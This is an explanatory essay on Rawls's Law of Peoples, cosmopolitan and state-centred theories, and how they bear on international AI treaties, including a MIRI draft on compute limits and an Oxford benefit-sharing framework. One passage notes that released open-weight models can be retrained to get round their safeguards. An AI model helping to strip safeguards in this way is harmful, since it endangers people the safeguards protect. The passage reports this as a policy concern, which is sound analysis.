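# Justice between states and the governance of advanced AI: Rawls's Law of Peoples, cosmopolitanism and state-centred views

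## The question and the basic ideas

International justice is the part of political philosophy about what states, and the people in them, owe one another across borders. It matters in practice when governments write common rules for a powerful technology, as many people now want them to do for advanced artificial intelligence (AI), meaning the most capable systems anyone can build.

Would it be fair for a treaty to forbid everyone to train AI systems above a certain size? Suppose one signatory is home to the companies that build the largest systems, while another has no such company and little prospect of one. The leading country would give up profits and perhaps some military strength. The other would give up nothing at first, but it would lose its chance to catch up, and its citizens might wait longer for whatever larger systems would have brought them.

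Someone who calls the treaty fair because both governments signed it takes consent as the standard. Consent is a weak standard when only one side can safely walk away, because a poor or frightened state will sign terms it would have refused on an equal footing. Others may call the treaty fair because the ceiling is the same for all, or unfair because another treaty would have done more for the people worst off under this one. The answer also depends on whom the treaty has to be fair to. Governments can sign away things their citizens need, so a fair bargain between two governments may be a poor one for most people in both countries.

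Philosophers who work on this question mostly start from a book about something else, namely justice inside a single country.

### Justice inside one society

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the American philosopher John Rawls asked how a society should divide the benefits of living together. People share an interest in cooperating because each does better than they would alone. But each also prefers a larger share of what they produce together, so they need principles of justice to decide who gets what.

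These principles apply to what he calls the basic structure, meaning the political constitution and the main economic and social arrangements, taken as one system. His examples include legal protection for freedom of thought, competitive markets, private property in the means of production, and the family. He begins there because these institutions shape people's prospects from birth, before anyone has had a chance to deserve anything. He adds that principles that suit the basic structure may not suit a private association, and he develops his own for a society imagined as "a closed system isolated from other societies".

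To find the principles, Rawls imagines a meeting, the original position, at which the parties choose them once and for all. The parties are rational and take no interest in one another's interests. They choose behind a veil of ignorance, without knowing their own class, wealth, intelligence, strength, temperament, or even idea of a good life. In Rawls's example, a man who knew he was rich might propose to count welfare taxes as unjust, and a man who knew he was poor would most likely propose the opposite. Without that knowledge, neither can tailor a principle to his own case. To give the parties a basis for choosing, Rawls assumes that they want "primary goods", such as rights, opportunities, income and wealth, which are useful whatever their aims turn out to be.

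The meeting never took place, and an imaginary agreement does not bind anyone as a signed contract does. Rawls replies that the conditions of the meeting only bring together limits on argument that people already accept, or would accept on reflection. He also tests the chosen principles against judgements that people hold firmly, such as that religious intolerance is unjust. If they clash, he revises either the description of the meeting or the judgement, and continues until the principles and judgements fit. He calls the result reflective equilibrium.

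That method leaves much room for dispute. Anyone who changes who the parties are, or what they know, may get different principles, and must then argue that the new setup is fairer. The choice of parties matters all the more because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position* explains, the device represents a general agreement among the members of an ongoing society, not the judgement of one impartial person, and across borders it is no longer obvious which society that is.

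Rawls argues that the parties would choose two principles. The first gives each person an equal right to the most extensive basic liberties compatible with the same liberties for others. These include the vote, free speech, liberty of conscience and freedom from arbitrary arrest. The second holds that social and economic inequalities are just only if they attach to positions open to all under fair equality of opportunity and are to the greatest benefit of the least advantaged. The latter condition is called the difference principle. The basic liberties have priority, so no gain in wealth can justify a loss of equal basic liberty.

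An example with invented figures shows how the difference principle works. An economy has two groups of equal size and a choice of three sets of institutions. Under set A, members of both groups can expect an income of 10. Under set B, the better-off can expect 18 and the worse-off 13, because higher rewards encourage effort and investment that raise output. Under set C, the figures are 30 and 12. The two incomes add up to 20 under A, 31 under B and 42 under C, so someone who cared only about the total would choose C. B is best under the difference principle because it gives the worse-off group the highest income. The inequality under B leaves that group 3 better off than equality under A would, but moving from B to C would give the richer group 12 more and the poorer group 1 less.

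Rawls's own example is the gap in prospects between entrepreneurs and unskilled workers. He holds that the gap is just only if lowering the entrepreneurs' prospects would make the workers even worse off. He does not claim that real economies work this way, but he thinks anyone who defends the gap must show that something like this is true.

The economist John Harsanyi, who had used a similar device in the 1950s, disagreed that the parties would be so cautious. He thought that people who did not know their future place would choose the option with the highest average, which in the example is C. The disagreement remains unresolved, and it also arises when the original position is applied to relations between countries.

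The difference principle rests partly on the conviction that nobody deserves their good luck in talents or family, an idea that became very important in debates about international justice. Rawls calls the outcome of this "natural lottery" morally arbitrary, and he objects to institutions that let it determine how much people get.

### The starting point in 1971

*A Theory of Justice* discusses relations between states in only a few pages, as part of its account of when a person may refuse to fight in a war. Rawls imagines a further meeting, of representatives of different nations. They know that their nations live under the normal circumstances of human life, but not how strong their own nation is. He expected "no surprises" from them and thought they would agree that nations are equal, that each may govern and defend itself, that treaties hold unless they serve an unjust purpose, and that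 even a just war may be fought only by certain means. None of these principles restricts how much richer one country may be than another.

Critics found this hard to square with the rest of the book. If the luck of being born into a rich family cannot justify a larger share, they asked, why should the luck of being born into a rich country? The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *International Distributive Justice* (2013), which traces the modern debate to Rawls's book, describes the complaint as being that he applied a universal moral theory only locally. It quotes critics including Charles Beitz, who argued from the economic interdependence of countries, and Thomas Pogge, who called nationality "just one further deep contingency", to be treated like race, gender and social class.

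The charge is serious but not decisive on its own. Rawls had not said that all undeserved luck should be corrected wherever it occurs. His principles were meant for a basic structure, and he had warned that the law of nations might need different principles, "arrived at in a somewhat different way". His critics must therefore also argue either that trade, finance and international bodies already form a global basic structure, or that duties of justice do not depend on shared institutions. Much of the later literature debates which of these claims, if either, is true.

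Rawls returned to justice between states late in life. It was one of several "problems of extension" that, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *John Rawls (1921—2002)*, he had set aside through the simplifying assumptions of *A Theory of Justice* (1971). He turned a lecture he gave in Oxford into an essay, *The Law of Peoples* (1993), but was never satisfied with it. He published a book of the same name in 1999.

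### Three families of answers

In *The Law of Peoples* (1999), Rawls has peoples make the agreement. A people, in his sense, is a politically organised society with a moral character, willing to offer others fair terms and to keep them even when it could gain by breaking them. He contrasts peoples with the states described in much international theory, which pursue only their own power, wealth and prestige. The representatives of peoples accept eight principles, most of them familiar from international law. One is a duty to assist societies that cannot yet sustain just or decent institutions, and it ends once they can. After that, a gap in wealth between two peoples is unjust only if it has unjust effects, such as making their dealings with each other unfair.

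This view is appealing because it leaves so much to each society. Rawls thinks it is good for people to belong to a particular political society and to be at home in its public life, and self-determination protects that good. A non-liberal society can be a full member without first becoming liberal, provided it is not aggressive, respects basic human rights and consults its own members. A people that runs its own affairs is also responsible for its own choices, such as how much to save. Terms that do not depend on shared beliefs are attractive when very different governments have to agree on one text.

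Cosmopolitans hold that individuals, wherever they live, are the ultimate units of moral concern, and that countries matter for what they do for individuals. Rawls illustrates how this differs from his own view with two societies, each internally just by his two principles, in which the worst-off people in one are poorer than the worst-off in the other. Suppose a transfer would help the poorer group and leave both societies just. Rawls's Law of Peoples gives no reason to prefer either making the transfer or not making it, but a cosmopolitan would make it.

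Cosmopolitanism as described so far is a moral claim, though people often confuse it with a proposal for world institutions. Rawls, following Immanuel Kant, expects that a world government would be either a global despotism or a fragile empire torn by civil strife. A cosmopolitan can agree with him and still judge every treaty between states by what it does for individual people. Proposals for a global tax, a world assembly or a worldwide regulator need further premises about what would work and who could control it, so a cosmopolitan could reject all three.

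The moral claim draws its strength from beliefs that liberals already hold. They reject inherited rank within their own countries, yet most people acquire citizenship much as nobles acquired their titles, by birth. Labels in this debate vary. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls "cosmopolitan" a rather unhelpful word and prefers "left institutionalist" for those who base worldwide distributive duties on shared global institutions.

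State-centred views, often called statism, hold instead that demanding duties of distributive justice, such as the difference principle, apply only or mainly among members of the same state. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two arguments for this view. Some philosophers appeal to coercion, arguing that because a state imposes and enforces laws on its members, it owes them a justification for their unequal shares that it does not owe to outsiders. Thomas Nagel goes furthest and denies that there are any duties of justice beyond the state, though he accepts humanitarian ones. Others appeal to nationality and the special ties of a shared culture and community.

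These views draw support from a distinction most people make in practice between buying from someone and the closer relation of living under the same laws. Brian Barry, in a passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, observes that trade in pottery and weapons goes back to prehistoric times, and that one would hardly describe the Beaker Folk of ancient Europe as a single cooperative enterprise with their trading partners. It is less clear that the comparison applies to a world in which countries share permanent trade rules and bodies that apply them. But it does put the burden of proof on those who think that exchange alone creates duties of equal sharing.

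The families overlap. Rawls agrees with state-centred writers that the difference principle does not apply across borders, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts him among the moderates in that group. He deserves separate treatment because he also sets out the terms on which peoples should deal with one another. A state-centred view is mainly a claim about where certain duties hold, so someone who accepts it still has to decide what a fair treaty would contain.

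### Two stages or one

Rawls's model has two stages. Representatives of citizens first choose principles for their own society. Representatives of peoples then choose principles for relations among peoples, in what he calls the second original position. The phrase "global original position", which also appears in the title of Chen's *Rawls and the Global Original Position*, usually means a rival proposal for a single meeting that represents every person in the world. It is easily confused with Rawls's second original position. Rawls rejects the rival proposal because, he argues, its parties would give everyone the rights of citizens in a liberal democracy, and so assume from the start that no other kind of society is acceptable.

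| | Domestic original position | Second original position | Global original position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom the parties represent | Citizens of one society, treated as closed | Peoples | Every person in the world |
| What they do not know | Their class, talents and idea of a good life | Their people's territory, population, relative strength, resources and level of development | Everything hidden in the domestic case, and their nationality too |
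| What they choose | Principles for the basic structure of that society | Principles for relations among peoples | Principles of justice for all persons |
| Who favours it | Rawls | Rawls | Some cosmopolitans |

At the international stage, Rawls presents the agreement among peoples in two steps, first for liberal peoples and then for decent non-liberal ones.

The invented treaty shows why the choice of original position matters, though this application is not Rawls's. In the second original position, a party asks which ceiling on AI systems its people could accept, whether that people turns out to host the leading companies or to have none. In the global original position, a party might turn out to be anyone, such as a shareholder in one of those companies, a farmer in the country without them, or a clerk in the rich country whose job the systems would replace. The clerk has a claim of her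 own, separate from her country's, only in the global original position.

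## What shared rules for advanced AI have to settle

The invented treaty had one term, a ceiling on the size of AI systems. A real agreement would need more. Somebody has to check that states keep to the ceiling, and a state with no large AI company may see little reason to sign unless it gets something in return. Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues, who proposed a framework convention on AI in 2024, divide the task into sharing the benefits of AI, addressing its risks, and making decisions about it that are legitimate worldwide. The work on risks is really two jobs, setting limits and enforcing them, because a government could accept a limit and still refuse to let foreign inspectors into its data centres. That makes four decisions:

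1. Restrictions: which AI systems and research the agreement forbids, and whether the same limits bind every country.
2. Checking and enforcement: who inspects whom, and what happens to a state that breaks the rules.
3. Benefits: who gets to use advanced AI, the hardware behind it, or the money it earns.
4. Membership and votes: which states take part, and how much each one's vote counts.

Two proposals from late 2025 show in detail what these decisions involve. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), is a full draft treaty that consists mostly of restrictions and ways to check compliance. *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Adan, Wiaterek et al., 2025), from the University of Oxford, focuses first on the people who may never share in AI's gains.

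### Who has the computing power

Companies train the most capable AI systems on thousands of specialised chips, so a country's share of the world's computing power (compute) roughly indicates what it could build. In *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (November 2025), the Paris Peace Forum estimated that the United States controlled about 75 per cent of global AI compute, China 15 per cent and the European Union 5 per cent. That leaves about 5 per cent for the rest of the world, including India, Japan, Britain, Africa and Latin America.

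An American company may own a data centre abroad, so control and location can differ, but both are unevenly spread across countries. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) found that a handful of countries, mostly in the Global North, host the vast majority of the major cloud companies' AI data centres. In January 2026, the NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* described compute, data and talent as heavily concentrated, and in February ECFR's *Reducing global imbalances in AI* described the divide between compute-rich and compute-poor regions as growing.

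The leading developers are in even fewer places. To estimate how many people work on the most advanced AI, Scher and colleagues counted the contributors that six companies had each listed for a major model. The three American companies, OpenAI, Google and Meta, listed 2,164 people in total, and the three Chinese ones, DeepSeek and the makers of Qwen and Kimi, listed 544. The count omits Anthropic and xAI, which are also American, because they publish no such figures. The measure is crude because the models date from different years and some companies credit people more generously than others, but no company from a third country is on the list.

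### The MIRI draft: restrictions and checking

Scher and colleagues define superintelligence as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. They believe that nobody knows how to control such a system and that building one could lead to human extinction, so they think states should postpone it, possibly for decades. They concede that the political will for their treaty does not exist, and they describe the numbers in it as best guesses.

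The draft limits AI training by the number of arithmetic operations a developer uses. It presents this as second best to limiting what a system can do, because nobody can confidently predict a system's abilities before training it.

| Operations used in training | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² | No approval needed |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ | Only with approval from American and Chinese inspectors, and only by methods on an approved list |
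| Above 10²⁴ | Banned, apart from exceptions for uses such as medical technology |
| Above 10²³, for further training of an existing model | Banned |

Sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would take about a week to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴. The ceiling is low by industry standards. DeepSeek used about three times as much computation to train its V3 model, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had exceeded the ceiling. People could keep using those models, but generally nobody could train new ones with that much computation.

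A limit on computing would not work for long by itself. Scher and colleagues report that, as methods improve, the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by about two-thirds each year. At that rate, a level that takes 10²⁴ operations to reach at the start would take 10²² a little over four years later. The draft therefore also restricts research on better general training methods, on training spread across unmonitored sites, and on more advanced AI chips. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery and climate modelling, remains unrestricted.

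The same limit applies to every party, but the parties start from different positions. Companies that trained large models before the treaty keep them, while a country that has none must rely on models that others release or rent out. Scher and colleagues do count the loss of the American lead as one of their plan's drawbacks.

To help detect cheating, each party must register every cluster of chips more powerful than sixteen H100s within 120 days and keep it in a declared facility open to inspectors. The chips may remain privately owned. Inspection gives the United States and China a special role. A Brazilian university that wanted to train a language model with 10²³ operations would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on its premises, while Brazilian inspectors would have no such power over a company in California. The United States and China also receive everything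 the agreement's technical body learns.

Any party can request a short-notice inspection of a suspicious site, but the Executive Council must approve it by consensus. Since the United States and China are the council's only initial members, either could apparently block an inspection of its own territory. The draft compensates by letting both rely on their own intelligence services, which works well for them but poorly for a state without spy satellites. It also allows less intrusive checks at facilities that are sensitive for national security, and acknowledges that this might hurt the agreement if others see it as unfair. However, only the council's members pay the regular budget, so poorer parties do not have to fund the inspectors.

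Enforcement normally starts with diplomacy and sanctions. If there is credible evidence that someone is trying to build superintelligence in breach of the limits, any party may take "Protective Actions", which include cyber sabotage, seizure of chips and military strikes. These must be a last resort, necessary and proportionate, and no state may use them to annex territory or change a regime. The council reviews each action. Few states could carry out a strike. Because the council works by consensus, a ruling against an American or Chinese strike would seem to need the vote of the state that launched it.

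### The MIRI draft: benefits, members and outsiders

The benefits of joining are mostly permissions. Members can buy AI chips with a presumption of approval and can keep running existing AI under supervision. A member needs the consent of the whole council to buy chip-making machines. The council may also cap the number of chips the world produces each year, but the draft has no rule for dividing that cap among countries. It also creates no fund for poorer members. When the technical body tests a new model, other members get access only if the model's owner agrees.

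A plan for a halt can include more than this. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023), an earlier plan that also included a global moratorium, would have let a joint international body develop safe systems and required the profits from member states' use of those systems to be shared equitably.

Scher and colleagues want nearly every country to join, but not on equal terms. The council appoints the head of the technical body, can veto that body's decisions, and can amend the treaty itself. Other members can suggest amendments, but the council can ignore them. Each member does have a representative in the division that interprets the research restrictions, and the council can admit new members to the council. The argument for a small council is that AI changes quickly, so few states should have to agree before the rules change, and that no agreement works without the two leading powers.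 *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) instead recommends open consultations with diverse participation in setting the agenda and the rules, and cites the United Nations climate convention as a precedent for equal participation.

Many countries are already excluded from such decisions. The 2024 United Nations report *Governing AI for Humanity* examined seven prominent AI initiatives outside the UN and found that seven countries were parties to all of them, while 118 countries, mostly in the Global South, were parties to none.

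A government that dislikes the terms of MIRI's draft agreement has no safe way to refuse them. The draft sets a presumption against selling AI chips or chipmaking equipment to states that stay out, and they too can be targets of Protective Actions. The justification is that a superintelligence built anywhere would endanger everyone, so no state can claim that building one is its own affair. A state that joins and later withdraws must give a year's notice, hand over or disable its large chip clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment, and remain subject to Protective Actions afterwards.

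### The Oxford framework: sharing under conditions of safety

Adan and colleagues define benefit-sharing as fair distribution of, and fair access to, AI's opportunities and gains "under conditions of safety". Their framework combines redistribution of economic gains, transfer of technology with help in building the capacity to use it, and non-proliferation of dangerous capabilities. It is mainly for "Global Majority" countries, roughly those of Africa, Asia and Latin America, and also considers what they need before they can use what they receive. Because the definition includes non-proliferation, a country's claim to share in AI does not extend to all of AI's capabilities.

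A companion piece, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Advancing safe and beneficial AI adoption in Global Majority countries* (2025), proposes mechanisms for the summit that India was to host in February 2026. One is public AI infrastructure modelled on India's digital payment system. It would offer multilingual datasets and models that are cheap to run, which countries could adapt for health care, farming or schools. Indian supercomputers could host the models, and partner countries would get computing credits and training for their officials and developers. The piece also suggests pooling patents and licensing AI on different terms to different countries, as has worked for some medicines.

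The proposed summit declaration would commit its signatories to open-weight models, which anyone may download and adapt. This is hard to combine with non-proliferation because, as *Beyond the Binary* (2026) points out, nobody can contain such a model after its release, and others can retrain it to get round its safeguards. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative favours modest baseline models and asks for safeguards on openness. This approach is probably enough for something like N-ATLAS, a Nigerian multilingual model. It is less clear what to do about a powerful general model that could teach chemistry to students and also help someone make a weapon. Somebody has to decide which models are safe to release, and the countries best equipped to judge are mostly those that already have powerful models.

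A benefit's value also depends on whether someone can take it back. ECFR warns that a small number of providers can restrict or withdraw access to AI, and recommends binding access rights and clauses that guarantee continuity. A country that owns chips is safer, though only for the few years they last. Chipmaking equipment would serve it for longer, and nobody can recall a model it has downloaded. But the more secure a benefit is for the recipient, the harder it is for anyone else to control its use. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* describes this conflict for compute. More compute in the Global South could reduce inequality between countries, but spreading it among many states could make responsible use harder to coordinate.

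In *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025), who helped write the framework, warn that sharing may reproduce dependence on the giver, and that it is becoming an instrument of American and Chinese rivalry, much like foreign aid. They add that international promises to share the benefits of outer space and of genetic resources did little for poorer countries. Those who favour sharing have mixed motives. GovAI's *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* lists inclusive growth and technological self-determination, but also geopolitical advantage, and notes that people now associated with the Trump administration have urged wider access to American AI to counter adversaries' influence. A country could receive substantial benefits under such a policy and still have no say in it. Okolo and Raji (2026) call for meaningful participation as well as redistribution.

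### Facts and forecasts about AI

Both proposals rest on beliefs about the technology, some much better supported than others.

AI can clearly do harm across borders, because people anywhere can run a model released in one country, including people who have removed its safeguards. The forecast that AI could cause human extinction is disputed. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of people who publish at leading AI conferences, in which 38 per cent gave at least a 10 per cent chance of an "extremely bad" outcome, such as extinction, if AI came to outperform humans at all tasks. The case for imposing rules on states that never signed up to them depends heavily on this forecast. If it is right, protection from superintelligence is a public good, which *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2025) defines as something available to all that each can use without leaving less for others.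 Every state then gains from the protection and is tempted to leave others to provide it. If the forecast is wrong, a long halt to AI development might still reduce other risks, but it would also deny poor countries decades of better medicine and cheaper expertise.

The lead of a few countries is also a fact, but nobody knows whether it will compound. It might if AI takes over the work of improving AI, because the country with the best systems would then improve them fastest. This has partly begun, and some large technology companies were already claiming in 2025 that AI wrote a substantial fraction of their code. Full automation of AI research is still a prediction, and the independent forecasters cited by Scher and colleagues gave median dates between 2028 and 2033. Other evidence suggests that followers can keep up. Scher and colleagues thought in 2025 that the nearest Chinese company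 would catch up within about six months of an American pause, and *Beyond the Binary* describes open-weight models as rapidly closing the gap with closed ones. Whether leads compound matters for the timing of any sharing, because a country that has to wait ten years for access may never recover if they do, but would lose only those ten years if leads erode.

AI is dual-use: the same system can serve civilian and military ends. Wiaterek and Snoeij give this as one reason why governments control the technology so tightly. It also makes trust between states harder, because a state that refuses to share AI may be preventing a real danger or protecting its own lead, and its neighbours often cannot tell which. *Voice and Access in AI* therefore recommends methods of safety assurance that would let states widen access without ignoring security.

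Private companies do most of the leading work, so governments negotiating a treaty do not own most of what they would be restricting or sharing. They would have to regulate it, tax it or buy it. Scher and colleagues note that if the United States took private chips by eminent domain, it would have to compensate the owners. Companies left to themselves have little reason to serve poorer countries, where, according to Wiaterek and Snoeij, they expect low profits and regulatory risk. Scher and colleagues also claim that one to ten people might end up controlling a superintelligence, but this is again a forecast.

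Finally, no country builds advanced AI alone. The American company Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips, TSMC in Taiwan makes around 90 per cent of the most advanced processors for them, and only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes the lithography machines needed to produce those processors. China's own supply chain is still emerging. People in poorer countries label the data on which companies train their models, and the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative lists exploitative data-labelling among the harms that fall disproportionately on developing countries. Whether these contributions give anyone a claim to a share of the results is a moral question. The contributors also have very unequal bargaining power. Taiwan could halt much of the industry by withholding its chips, while a country that supplies data labellers could probably be replaced.

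## Rawls's agreement among peoples, step by step

A country that supplies data labellers cannot bargain over AI as an equal with one that makes the chips. Rawls designed the second original position to keep that kind of advantage from shaping the terms, so its parties do not know how strong their own people is. He works out the agreement to answer the limited question of what foreign policy a reasonably just liberal people ought to follow.

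In the 1993 essay Rawls explains why he reaches this question by working outwards from a single society. Utilitarians apply one principle, based on welfare, to every case. Rawls takes subjects one at a time and adjusts the original position to each. He starts with the institutions of a closed democratic society, then turns to matters such as future generations and relations with other societies. Principles chosen later must give way to those chosen earlier, or at least fit with them. He admits that nothing guarantees this is the best order, and says there is "no clear initial answer" to whether one should begin with the whole world instead. He starts with a single society because he has already worked out the domestic case, and because peoples organised by governments exist almost everywhere, so any feasible principles must be acceptable to them. These practical reasons will not satisfy someone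 who doubts that the world should consist of separate countries.

### Whom the parties represent

Rawls's liberal people has three features. Its government is a reasonably just constitutional democracy that answers to the voters and does not take direction from large private and corporate interests hidden from the public. Its citizens share what John Stuart Mill called "common sympathies", a sense of belonging together that makes them want to live under the same government. And it has a moral character, so it keeps to fair terms as long as others do.

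Rawls avoids the word "state" because international law traditionally gave sovereign states the right to go to war for their own interests and the right to do as they liked with the people inside their borders. Parties who represented states would bring both rights to the meeting. Since they represent peoples instead, a government has only the powers that the agreement gives it. Rawls notes that international law has also moved toward limiting both rights since the Second World War. Individuals have no representatives of their own at this meeting, which is the main complaint of those who want one original position for everyone in the world.

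Real populations often don't fit this description well. Thomas Pogge, in *The Incoherence between Rawls's Theories of Justice*, asks whether the Kurds, the Maori and the Sami count as peoples, and whether someone can belong to more than one people. Rawls does not settle these questions. He acknowledges that conquest and immigration have brought together groups with different languages and memories in most democracies, and says he starts with the simple case in the hope that its principles will help with harder ones.

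### What they know and what they want

The veil hides a people's size, strength, resources and level of development, but each party knows that it represents a liberal people, and therefore that its people's circumstances are good enough for constitutional democracy. The parties risk much less than those in the domestic original position, who have to guard against ending up at the bottom of society with very little. Since even the least fortunate of these peoples can sustain just institutions, a party has less reason to insist on raising the lowest position as far as possible.

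The domestic veil also hides citizens' religions and ideas of a good life. The second veil has no such views to hide from the representatives of liberal peoples because, Rawls argues, a liberal society as a whole has no religion or philosophy, although its citizens do.

The parties try to protect their people's independence, territory and security, its free institutions and culture, and its citizens' well-being. They also care about its self-respect, which rests on its history and achievements and leads it to insist that others recognise it as an equal. Rawls takes this idea from Jean-Jacques Rousseau and adds that a just people willingly gives others the same recognition. The parties have no interest in making their people richer or more powerful than its neighbours. Rawls counts the pursuit of relative economic strength among the motives that distinguish states from peoples, so he excludes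 it before the parties deliberate.

### What they choose between

In the domestic original position, the parties compare Rawls's two principles of justice with rivals such as utilitarianism. In the second original position, where the parties represent peoples, they are given no list of rivals to compare. Rawls takes eight principles from the history and practice of international law, and says that the parties reflect on their advantages and "see no reason to depart from them". He does briefly explain that a utilitarian principle would fail because no people would accept, as a first principle, that benefits to another people could outweigh hardships imposed on itself.

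The parties' work is mostly to interpret principles, such as the right to go to war. European states long claimed that they could fight for territory, religion or glory. Liberal peoples have no use for such a right, because they can buy what they lack and have no official faith to spread. They therefore limit war to self-defence, which includes helping to defend allies. The parties also interpret the duty not to intervene in other countries. Without exceptions, it would protect a government that enslaved part of its own population, so the parties' concern for human rights leads them to allow intervention in grave cases.

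Any proposal must also meet Rawls's criterion of reciprocity. Those who propose terms must believe that others could reasonably accept those terms as equals, without being manipulated or pressured because they are in a weaker position. A treaty that a small country signs only because a large one threatens its trade would fail this test, even though both governments consented.

### The eight principles

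The list in *The Law of Peoples* comes to this:

1. Peoples are free and independent, and other peoples must respect their freedom and independence.
2. Peoples keep their treaties and other undertakings.
3. Peoples are equal, and each is a party to the agreements that bind it.
4. Peoples do not intervene in one another's affairs.
5. Peoples may fight in self-defence but may not start a war for any other reason.
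6. Peoples honour human rights.
7. Peoples observe certain limits on how they fight.
8. Peoples help others whose unfavourable conditions prevent them from having a just or decent political and social system.

Rawls calls the list incomplete. He thinks the principles on human rights and the conduct of war would be unnecessary if every society were well-ordered, since such societies respect human rights anyway and do not fight one another. A people may not use its right to independence to subjugate another, so he denies that the American South had a right to secede in 1860–61 to preserve slavery.

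Rawls takes borders for granted in these principles, although he concedes that they are historically arbitrary. He defends them much as people often defend private property. He argues that land tends to deteriorate unless someone is responsible for looking after it and bears the loss if they fail. A people has that responsibility for its own territory and for the size of its population. If it neglects either, it may not compensate by conquering another people's territory or moving into it without consent. Rawls applies the same idea of responsibility to wealth.

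### Trade, lending and a confederation

The eight principles contain little about economic life, so Rawls has the parties also agree on guidelines for cooperation. He imagines three organisations. The first keeps trade fair, and he compares it with GATT, the agreement that governed much of world trade before the World Trade Organization. The second is a cooperative bank from which peoples can borrow, which he compares with the World Bank. The third is a Confederation of Peoples with a role like that of the United Nations.

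Trade shows how the veil works. Suppose the parties believe that free and competitive markets, suitably regulated, benefit everyone in the long run, but none of them knows whether its people has a large or a small economy. Each would then accept standards that keep markets competitive, because it might represent a small economy that a cartel could exploit. Rawls also assumes that the larger and wealthier nations will not try to monopolise the market or form a cartel. In a footnote he adds that market dealings stay fair only if peoples maintain fair background conditions from one generation to the next. Otherwise, unjustified inequalities among peoples will gradually develop.

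Equality among peoples does not require identical terms. Larger peoples may put more into the bank, pay higher dues to the confederation and receive proportionately larger returns. Rawls thinks the parties would accept such differences once their equal standing is secure, much as citizens accept some inequalities within their own society. He does not give a voting rule. He says peoples must correct any "unjustified distributive effects" an organisation has, but he gives no test for which effects are unjustified.

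### Why there is no difference principle

The kind of society the parties represent partly explains this. In the 1993 essay, Rawls asks only that a liberal society secure basic rights and liberties, give them high priority, and ensure that all citizens have adequate means to use them. It need not follow the difference principle even among its own citizens. Rawls leaves out this principle and other strongly egalitarian features of his domestic theory because he can construct the law of peoples without them, and omitting them makes the account more general.

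In the 1999 book, Rawls considers three reasons for reducing inequality within a country and asks whether they also apply between peoples. The first is to relieve the hardships of the poor. He thinks the duty of assistance does this between peoples, and that once every people has a working liberal or decent government, the gap need not be narrowed further. The second is that inequality can lead people to treat the poor as inferiors. Rawls replies that once every people has such a government, citizens of a poorer country have no good grounds for feeling inferior, because each people decides for itself how much wealth matters. The third is political fairness. Within a country, wealth can buy influence over elections and laws, and Rawls recommends public funding of campaigns to prevent this. Between peoples, he relies on their equal representation behind the veil of ignorance, fair standards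 for trade, and the correction of unjustified effects. This answer is the least secure of the three, because a rich country can use its wealth to get its way in negotiations, and Rawls proposes nothing as definite as public campaign funding to stop it.

Rawls also thinks that a people's wealth depends mainly on its political culture, its traditions and the industriousness of its members. Japan has done well with few natural resources, while Argentina has had serious difficulties despite having many. He conjectures that, apart from marginal cases, no society is so short of resources that it could not become well-ordered if it were reasonably governed.

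Rawls uses an example to argue against a permanent duty to equalise. Two liberal or decent countries start with the same wealth and population. One decides to industrialise and save more, while the other prefers a more pastoral and leisurely life. Decades later, the first is twice as rich. Under a global principle of equality with no end point, the first would pay taxes to benefit the second for as long as the gap lasted, even though each people had lived as it chose. Rawls finds this unacceptable, and he reaches the same verdict when the gap arises because women in one country freely choose to have more children than women in the other.

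The example is persuasive if the people who live with the results made the choice, but Pogge points out that they often did not. Decades later, many citizens will have been born after the decision, and in a decent hierarchical society the poorest may have had no vote. Luck may also have affected the outcome. Inside a country, Rawls does not make children bear the full consequences of their parents' failure to save, and Pogge asks why he should treat a country's next generation so differently.

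Rawls objects to a principle that never stops applying. The duty of assistance has a target and ends once a society can run just or decent institutions, even if that society is still relatively poor. Rawls concedes that an egalitarian principle with a similar target might differ from his own only in practical matters such as taxation and administration. So he does not reject all redistribution, and he and egalitarians disagree mostly about what peoples owe one another once all of them have working institutions.

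### Five kinds of society

So far only liberal peoples have taken part in the agreement. Rawls divides societies into five kinds and asks how liberal peoples should treat the other four.

| Kind of society | What marks it | How others should treat it |
|---|---|---|
| Liberal people | A reasonably just constitutional democracy | As a full and equal member of the Society of Peoples |
| Decent people | Not liberal, but peaceful, respectful of human rights and willing to consult its members | As a full and equal member of the Society of Peoples |
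| Outlaw state | Refuses to comply with the Law of Peoples, through aggression or by violating human rights | With criticism and pressure, and with force in self-defence or in grave cases |
| Burdened society | Lacks the political culture, skills or resources to become well-ordered | With assistance until it can |
| Benevolent absolutism | Respects human rights but gives its members no meaningful political role | As outside the well-ordered peoples, but with a right to defend itself |

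Only liberal and decent peoples send representatives to the second original position. A burdened society therefore has no say in the terms of the duty of assistance, even though the duty exists to help it.

A society of the type Rawls describes in detail must meet two criteria to count as decent. First, it must have no aggressive aims and must pursue its interests through diplomacy, trade and other peaceful means. Second, its legal system must meet three conditions. The law must secure human rights for all members. It must impose duties that people can recognise as fitting their shared idea of justice, and not merely as commands backed by force. Judges and other officials must sincerely and reasonably believe that the law serves the common good, and be willing to defend it in public.

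The members of such a society need not have equal votes. They take part in politics through groups, each with its own representatives, in what Rawls calls a decent consultation hierarchy. The rulers decide, but they must listen to every group, take objections seriously and give reasons. If dissenters find the answer unsatisfactory, they may protest again, and the government must give them a fuller reply. Rawls allows that other arrangements might also be decent.

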